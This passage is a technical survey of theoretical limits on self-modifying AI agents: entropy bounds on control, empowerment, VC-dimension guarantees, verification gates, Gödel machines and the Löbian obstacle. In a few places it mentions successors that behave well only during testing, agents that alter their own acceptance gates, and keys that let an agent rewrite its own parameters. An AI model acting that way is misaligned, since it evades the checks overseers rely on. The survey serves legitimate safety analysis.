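3. Someone who does not know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X') ≥ H(X'|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

### Four equally likely states

Suppose a module of the agent is in one of four equally likely modes, numbered 0 to 3, so H(X) = 2 bits. The agent can advance the mode by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, with 0 following 3. These actions only permute the modes, so all four remain equally likely whatever a blind agent does, and R_blind is zero.

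Now suppose the agent has a one-bit sensor that distinguishes modes 0 and 1 from modes 2 and 3. The agent advances by two places if the sensor indicates the higher pair, and otherwise does nothing. The module always ends up in mode 0 or 1, so the agent removes exactly one bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits, and the same strategy removes that amount.

The limit applies to each reading. Once the agent knows the mode is 0 or 1, it can advance the mode by one place, to 1 or 2, and read the sensor again. The sensor distinguishes 1 from 2, so the agent can then identify the mode and move it to 0.

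Other actions change the limit:

- Suppose one available action sends modes 0 and 1 to 0 and modes 2 and 3 to 1, while another does the reverse. Either action removes one bit blind. With the one-bit sensor, the agent can always choose the action that leads to mode 0, which removes both bits.
- A reset action that sends every mode to 0 removes both bits blind, so the agent doesn't need the sensor.

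Restoring a backup is a reset, so an agent that keeps a trusted copy of its program can undo a failed edit without finding out what went wrong. It needs information to make the copy trustworthy, but it can gather that beforehand. Adding a backup routine can therefore change R_blind for all the agent's later modifications. The theorem assumes a fixed set of actions, and Touchette and Lloyd left it to future work to study controllers that learn and adapt.

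### What the bound leaves out

One bit of observation can improve the result by more than one bit, although the bound is easy to misread as ruling this out. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gives an example in which the state and the action are both strings of five bits. If they match, the new state is 00000. If not, it is chosen at random from the other 31 strings.

Suppose the state is one of two equally likely strings. With one bit of information, the agent can always match the string, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind agent matches it only half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits. One bit of observation therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because R_blind is the maximum over all starting distributions. That maximum is zero here, and a blind agent reaches it if it already knows the state.

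R_blind can also be negative, when a system becomes less predictable whatever a blind controller does. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the control of a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which a number x changes at each step to rx(1 − x). For r = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, or 0.59 bits. A controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. If its sensor measures x only to within an interval of fixed width, it can't confine x to a range narrower than about 1.5 times that width. In the simulations, the controlled range was always slightly above this limit. Similarly, an agent whose successors drift away from their design has to gain at least as many bits of information from inspecting each successor as the drift adds in uncertainty, unless it has a reset.

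A more basic limitation is that entropy measures how predictable a result is, not how good it is. Deleting the successor removes all uncertainty about its behaviour and requires no observation. If the reset in the four-mode example always led to a useless mode, it would still count as removing both bits. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions, which can penalise bad results as well as unpredictable ones.

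### How much one bit of observation can unlock

The researcher John Wentworth asked on LessWrong how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. In his setup, an agent receives a randomly chosen goal G, makes an observation O that is independent of G, and takes an action that leads to an outcome Y. He measured the agent's bits of optimisation by the maximum of the mutual information I(G;Y) over all ways of choosing actions, rather than by predictability. An agent that can bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes on demand has 10 bits.

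Suppose a light is on when two switches are in different positions. The agent controls one switch, and a coin toss sets the other. If the agent can't see the other switch, the light is on half the time whatever it does, so it has zero bits of optimisation. If it can see the other switch, it can choose whether the light is on, so it has one bit. Wentworth conjectured that n bits of observation can never add more than n bits of optimisation.

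He soon found a counterexample, building on other people's attempts. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. Otherwise the output is zero. A sender who has to guess the password has a capacity of about a million times 2^(−50), or roughly a billionth of a bit. A sender who has seen the password has a capacity of about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added about a million bits of optimisation.

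This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because the two definitions measure different things. When the sender doesn't know the password, the output is almost certain to be zero, so there is hardly any entropy to remove, but the sender lacks a choice of outcomes.

In a version with a single bit of observation, the agent submits an n-bit number, and the gain from observing grows with n. The outcome is that number if its last bit matches a hidden coin toss, and zero otherwise. An agent that has seen the coin can choose among about 2^(n−1) outcomes, which is n − 1 bits of optimisation. One that has not seen it gets its number through half the time, which is worth about n/2 bits. Wentworth tentatively concluded that one bit of observation can roughly double the bits of optimisation, plus a small extra term. The extra term is needed because in the example of the light, one bit of observation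 raised them from zero to one. dr s (2023) says in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimisation.

Both answers are right, since one is about the ratio and the other about the difference. For a fair coin toss, a short argument gives a limit. Let C_0 be the bits of optimisation available if everyone knows that the coin shows 0, and C_1 the bits available if everyone knows that it shows 1.

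- An agent that sees the coin gets at most the average of C_0 and C_1, and so at most the larger of them.
- An agent that doesn't see it can act as if the coin showed the more favourable side. It is right half the time, so it gets at least half the larger figure, minus at most one bit because the outcome may not reveal what the coin showed.

Seeing the coin can therefore raise the bits of optimisation to at most twice the blind figure plus two. With n = 1,000, they rise from about 500 to 999. The gain has no fixed limit, but one bit of observation can add a million bits only if the agent already had nearly a million. Each further bit of observation can double the figure again, and 50 doublings turn a billionth of a bit into about a million bits.

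Some commenters thought the password example was artificial, because the world does not usually give large rewards for short secret strings. Others answered that bank accounts and safes work this way. Someone has already built the lock and what it protects, and the password only gives access. The same is true of the credentials for the computers an agent runs on. A 256-bit key might let the agent rewrite trillions of bits of its own parameters, but the key contains no information about which changes would help.

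*Measuring Optimization Power* defines bits of optimisation differently, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a random choice would produce an outcome at least as good. Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 10 bits. A reset that leads to the best of the four modes scores two bits without any observation, and one that leads to the worst scores zero. Unlike entropy, this measure therefore depends on what the agent wants.

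### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a related measure called empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations, so it measures how much the agent can change what it will sense. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the extremes as zero bits for an agent whose actions have no effect and log N bits for one that can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states.

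A robot is on a large grid, away from the walls. At each step it can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. If every action works as intended, the robot's empowerment over one step is the logarithm of the number of results its sensors can distinguish. A column sensor detects only whether the robot has moved east, west or neither. A row sensor does the same for north and south. The designers can also add an arm that sets a switch to on or off during each step.

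| Equipment | Results it can tell apart | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| column sensor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| column and row sensors | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| both sensors and the arm | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| both sensors, the arm and a switch sensor | 10 | 3.32 bits |

The arm adds nothing to the robot's empowerment until the robot can sense the switch. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes the same problem with a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where it is. The row sensor raises empowerment without changing the robot's effect on the world, so higher empowerment does not always mean more influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explicitly includes a sensor in its definition of empowerment to select the parts of the state that the agent wants to control.

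An agent can reach more outcomes in more steps. In two steps, the robot with both position sensors can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. This is less than twice the one-step value of 2.32 bits because different routes can lead to the same square. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment in which the agent observes the state as it acts and the whole path counts. Over T steps, this version is at most T times the logarithm of the number of actions, which here is 4.64 bits for two steps.

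Empowerment measures an agent's potential to affect the world. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the agent calculates this potential without having to act on it. A robot with 3.32 bits of empowerment might stand still forever, so a gain in empowerment is not by itself a gain in capability.

### Building a wider channel

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that calculating a channel's capacity means varying the inputs while keeping the channel fixed. An agent that installs a new sensor or limb changes the channel, so the old capacity no longer limits what it can do.

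The old channel still affects the agent's transition to the new one. Suppose the robot with both position sensors must spend 20 steps doing nothing but assembling the arm and the switch sensor. It gives up about 46 bits of choice. The new equipment adds one bit per step, so the robot makes up the loss after another 47 steps. Over 1,000 steps, its actions can carry at most about 3,260 bits, compared with 2,320 if it had built nothing.

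The old channel also limits how many different devices the robot can choose to build. Without other input, twenty steps with five possible actions at each step can select at most 5^20 designs, or about 10^14. This limits the number of designs but not what each device can do, as with successors selected by feedback. If there is a finished camera in a cupboard, the robot can fetch it in a few steps, and the camera may then supply millions of bits per second. The camera's complexity was already in the surroundings, as with the product of von Neumann's constructor.

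If there is no camera to fetch, the agent must find a design for one in its own program, work it out by computation or learn it from observation, and the bounds on each of these apply. It also needs materials, energy, time and often other people's permission. For most agents, these constraints would matter long before the physical limits on storage and speed. None of them is a fixed number of bits that could be calculated from the agent's present sensors and limbs.

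## Whether an agent can tell that a successor is better

Before an agent installs a new sensor or replaces its program, it has to judge whether the change is an improvement. It can test the successor on examples, run a procedure that inspects the successor's code to determine whether it is better, or look for a proof that it is. Theorems limit all three methods. Most of these theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible successor or every possible source of data, and an agent often needs only a weaker guarantee.

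### Testing one successor and choosing among many

Suppose an agent has built a single successor and wants to know its error rate, the share of tasks it gets wrong. The agent tries it on n new tasks, drawn at random from the same source as the tasks the successor will face later. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the measured error rate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

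of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. The successor's size does not appear in the formula, so testing a network with a trillion parameters takes no more examples than testing a simple rule.

Choosing among many candidates with the same data is harder, because the best score may belong to a candidate that was just lucky. If the agent fixes N candidates before it looks at the data, 2N/δ replaces 2/δ in the formula. With a million candidates, the margin grows only to 3.0 points. But a learner often chooses from an infinite family of rules, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two, and the formula needs a finite N.

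The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count of rules. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a family can label "yes" or "no" in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least k" can label any single number either way, but none of them labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many of them. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, it is 3.

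A family with a VC dimension of d can fit any labels on some set of d inputs, even random ones, so a perfect fit to that many examples may mean nothing. With m examples, the measured error rates of all the rules in the family are, with high probability, within roughly

√(d/m)

of the true ones at the same time, leaving out a constant factor and a small term for the confidence level. With d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, this gives 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With d = 100,000 it gives 1, which is no information at all, since every error rate is between 0 and 1. Narrowing the margin from 10 points to one takes 100 times as many examples.

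### When an agent can change what it is able to learn

Learning theory usually assumes that the family of rules stays the same. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, drop this assumption. They sort self-modifications along five axes:

- algorithmic: how the agent trains, for example its step sizes and when it stops
- representational: which family of rules it chooses from
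- architectural: how its parts connect and how information flows between them
- substrate: what kind of machine it runs on and how much memory it has
- metacognitive: how it selects and approves changes

In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its distribution-free guarantees if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. A distribution-free guarantee means that a certain number of examples will be enough for a given accuracy, whatever source the data come from.

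If the VC dimension is finite, the √(d/m) bound holds for whatever rule the agent ends up with. If it is infinite, a standard argument shows that no number of examples is enough for all sources. Suppose the reachable rules can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way, and coin tosses determine the correct labels. An agent that has seen m examples knows at most half of the labels and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Yet one of the reachable rules gets them all right. When the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m.

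An early version of the paper only required each successor to have a limited VC dimension, which does not prevent the agent from memorising its data. A successor that is a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if the agent can pick any such successor after seeing the data, it can pick one that reproduces whatever labels it saw. The revised version therefore measures the VC dimension of all the reachable rules as one family.

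The other axes matter mainly through their effect on this family of rules. A new architecture matters only because of the rules it makes available, and no change of training method can restore the guarantee once the family is too large. Moving to another general-purpose computer affects speed but not the number of examples needed. Losing memory, however, can limit what the agent learns. The rules "yes if the number is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn, but a machine with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so it cannot distinguish more than 1,024 values of k, however many examples it sees.

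Wang and colleagues bound the VC dimension of a common type of neural network by a constant times W log W, where W is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, W log W is about 20 million. If the constant were 1, a margin of 10 points would take two billion examples under the theorem. In practice, large neural networks often do well on new data after training on far fewer examples than such bounds require.

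Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that a single oversized model may generalise well, because training tends to favour some solutions over others. But they argue that an agent that enlarges itself over hundreds of edits accumulates a risk that no such tendency can offset. Their theorem does not establish this, because it shows only that an agent beyond the boundary fails on some source of data, which may not be the data it encounters. Other guarantees can also apply to large models, including one by Zhu, Alur and Kang based on the compressed size of an update.

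The boundary also concerns a guarantee made before the agent sees any data. An agent that has crossed the boundary can still test a finished successor on 10,000 fresh tasks and estimate its error rate to within 1.4 percentage points.

### The Two-Gate rule

To keep a self-modifying agent inside the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that it accept a change only if the successor passes two gates.

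1. Capacity: the successor's rule belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.
2. Validation: on data kept separate from the training data, the successor's measured error rate is lower than the present agent's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the margin of error for the capped family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.

Each of the two measured error rates is off by at most ε, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ means a true improvement of at least τ. The margin ε holds for the whole family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes, provided nobody uses those data to set K, ε or τ.

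This also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its error rate starts at 20%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

The rule is very strict with realistic numbers. With K = 1,000 and 100,000 validation examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a successor has to score more than 20 points better. An agent with a 15% error rate could never replace itself, because even a perfect successor would score only 15 points better. With 10 million examples, the requirement falls to just over two points.

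Wang and colleagues suggest letting K grow in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, K could be 100 and √(K/m) would be 0.1. With 100 million examples, K could be 10,000 and √(K/m) would be 0.01. The agent could then keep growing as long as it kept collecting data. However, the revised version states that the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the gates or if every change to them preserves the same cap.

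The early version reports two small experiments. In one, an agent could replace its model with polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30, using 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. An agent that accepted every larger model whose training error did not rise ended with a test error of 40.9%. An agent using the Two-Gate rule stopped after a few changes, with a test error of 35.0%. Since 35% of the labels were flipped at random, no model could have an expected test error below 35%.

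The experiment supports the capacity gate less than it seems to. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients, and the cap was also 31. If the experimenters counted capacity this way, the cap excluded none of the models, and every rejection came from the validation gate. They also set the constant in the formula for ε to 0.1, which makes ε about 7.5 points. With a constant of 1, a successor would have had to improve by more than 150 points, so none could have passed.

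In the other experiment, the family of rules was fixed, and the safe agent stopped training early, once its step sizes added up to 2.5. The gap between its test error and training error stayed smaller than it did for an agent that trained for all 50,000 steps. A small gap does not by itself show that a model is good, because an untrained model also has almost no gap.

An agent can also reuse validation data without a cap on its successors' capacity if it learns little from each test. Suppose it sees only "accept" or "reject" after each one, and nothing else about the validation data reaches it. Fewer than 2^F different successors could then come up over F tests, so N = 2^F in the formula for a fixed list. With 10,000 validation tasks, all the measured error rates are within 6.0 points of the true ones after 100 tests, and within about 19 points after 1,000. These margins grow with the number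 of bits the agent has extracted from the validation data, but not with the size of the successors.

All these margins assume that the successor's later tasks come from the same source as the test tasks. A successor that takes on harder tasks, or whose own actions change what it encounters, may do much worse than its test score suggests.

### A procedure that always reaches a verdict

Test data can show whether a successor is better only within a margin of error. The successor's code determines its behaviour exactly, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can read the code and decide for certain, for every successor, whether it is better.

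A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a procedure that takes the present agent p and a proposed successor q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

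No gate can accept every successor that is an improvement and reject every one that is not. Let a program's score be its output, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on p and on q's own text, which q can reproduce by the same method used in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so q is no better than p and the gate should have rejected it. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so q is better than p and the gate should have accepted it.

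This is close to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than p" is such a property once p is fixed. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly restates Rice's theorem, though their proof also constructs the program that defeats a given gate. The argument extends to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

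The paper then considers a task that looks easier because the searcher doesn't have to judge every candidate. The searcher reads the code of a program that generates a list of proposals, and must return one improvement on p whenever the list contains any. No searcher can always do this either. Suppose the first proposal is a program that runs the searcher on the generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks this proposal and 1 otherwise, and all the other proposals are copies of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

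Giving the gate random choices does not help. If a gate always halts and errs with probability at most one third, another program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the more likely verdict, which gives a gate that is always right and uses no randomness. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. The theorem therefore does not cover human reviewers, but the exemption is no reason to think they would judge these programs correctly.

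### What a time limit restores and what it hides

The impossibility disappears if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. A searcher can then generate a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on generating each one, run each for T steps, compare the results with the present agent's, and return the first improvement. This searcher always halts and is never wrong about this score. The limits can be arbitrarily large, and can depend on the agent, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

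The self-referential program is harmless here because it runs out of time and scores 0. To do the opposite of what the searcher predicts, it has to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps because the searcher itself runs candidates for T steps.

Capability within stated limits of time and memory is decidable whenever the number of tasks is finite and a program can check the answers. The theorem about gates is a limit on judging what a program would do if it could run forever.

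Judging by a time-limited score has its own problem, which Moser and colleagues illustrate with a chain of successors. Each new version answers one more task quickly but can no longer answer another at all. With ten tasks, the chain runs as follows.

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly | Never solved | Solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
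| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is perfect for the time-limited score accepts every change, since that score rises from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve at all falls from 10 to 5. No program in the chain tries to deceive the gate or refers to itself.

Whether this counts as a decline depends on what the time limit is for. For someone who needs an answer within the limit, version 5 is the best of the six and version 0 is useless. The chain shows a risk in cases where the limit exists only to keep testing practical. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger time limit, which would reveal the slow answers lost with each change. It is not known how fast the loss can grow if proposals adapt to the schedule of these tests.

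### Proving that a change is worth making

An agent can avoid false approvals by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the resources that computing uses, the known properties of the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to everything that might happen.

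The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with an attempted proof. It stops when it proves a "target theorem", which states that running the paired program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is. The machine then runs that program, which can change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal" because the alternative is to continue searching, and the value of continuing already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more, the machine could not prove the target theorem, assuming its axioms are consistent. The machine therefore chooses correctly between switching and waiting, given its axioms and its current search method. If the axioms about the environment are false, a proven improvement can still be harmful.

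The machine can still learn from experience even though it requires proof. It can add what it observes, including the contents of its own memory, to a proof as a theorem. Its axioms also cover probability, so it could prove that a successor with certain test results has a higher expected utility without calculating the utilities exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used routine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

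A Gödel machine's original proof search divides its time among proof techniques in the same way as the blind search behind Levin's Kt. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than using the best technique from the start. But for a technique 100 bits long, that factor is about 2^100, far too large for any real machine. The machine can rewrite its search to make it faster, but it has to use the original search to find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite.

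Some improvements also have no proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the machine's axioms leave some true statements unproved, and these can include statements that a successor is better, as with Legg's powerful predictors. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only successors proved better in a sound system misses infinitely many improvements, as measured by their simple score. Calling q better than p requires knowing that p scores 0, which may mean knowing that p never halts, and no program can list all such facts. But a program can list everything that a fixed system proves. If the system missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add those to the list and so list every improvement, which is impossible.

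Schmidhuber is not troubled that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it cannot prove, since he thinks people cannot do much with unprovable improvements either. But he seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. People adopt many changes because they worked in trials, without a proof that even the expected benefit is positive. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms already specified how much weight to give such trials.

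A further obstacle arises when the successor will also act on proofs. Suppose the agent reasons in a system T, and the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor without examining each future action, the agent would like to prove that whatever T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S. The agent can therefore establish this trust only for actions it can prove safe itself, which defeats the purpose of delegating to a more capable successor. It can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, just as standard set theory proves the consistency of arithmetic, but then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last. Moser and colleagues trace work on this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff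 in 2013 and to Soares and Fallenstein in 2015. It does not affect an agent that checks each successor by testing it, or one that can work out exactly what the successor will do.

### Mistakes over many generations

Even a reliable test may fail if the agent uses it many times. If the test accepts a worse successor 1% of the time, and the agent tests 100 worse successors, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%. To keep the total risk within 5% forever, the agent has to make the test stricter over time, so that the risks of all the individual tests add up to at most 5%.

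A stricter rule for accepting successors also rejects more good ones. Suppose that no test result is more than L times as likely to come from a better successor as from a worse one. Any rule then accepts a better successor at most L times as often as a worse one. If the risks of accepting a worse successor add up to 5% over all proposals, the expected number of better successors the rule ever accepts is at most 0.05 × L, or five when L = 100, even if every proposal is an improvement.

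The argument depends on L staying fixed, but an agent can usually raise L by testing for longer. Suppose a better successor solves 60% of tasks and a worse one solves 50%. The better one is 1.2 times as likely to solve a single task, but about 80 million times as likely to solve 100 in a row. If the agent slowly lengthens its tests with each generation, it can keep the total risk low and still accept most improvements. Longer tests do not help against a harmful successor that behaves exactly like a good one during testing, because every result is equally likely from either and L is therefore 1.

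An agent may also choose its successors slightly badly, without any test. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, if it judges the consequences by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality.

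In their model, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. The most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. The agent's choices at the start are almost optimal, in that they cost it at most ε of this total. Let δ be the expected loss at step t, measured by the rewards from then on. At the start, that loss is worth γ^(t−1) × δ, and this cannot exceed ε. The loss at step t is therefore at most

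ε / γ^(t−1),

or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor γ of this bound, so it describes a real possibility.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound starts at 0.01 out of a possible 100, reaches 1 after about 460 steps, and reaches 100 after about 917. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can decline sooner. With γ = 0.9 and the same relative error, its loss can reach the maximum after about 87 steps.

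Despite the exponential growth, a single decision can cause this, without a long series of compounding small mistakes. At the start, the agent values everything after step 917 at about 0.01. It could therefore arrange to turn into a completely useless successor at that point, and the decision would still count as almost optimal. If discounting reflects what the designers want, little is lost. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with the case where designers care about the long run and use discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

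The decline also requires successors that are worse at optimising than the original. They prove that in any situation where the current version of the agent is within ε of the best possible choice, the loss is at most ε. An agent that could check this for each successor would be safe from the decline, so its safety depends on how reliable the check is. They assume unlimited self-modification and no correction by people, and they analyse the worst case, so they do not claim that a typical agent would decline this way.

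The results are different for agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. Such an agent never chooses a successor that it judges to be worse, so its possible loss does not grow over time. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of 100, however often it modifies itself. But the possible loss can be large from the start. If the agent's predictions of its next observation are off by up to one percentage point at each step, the bound on its loss is 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that.
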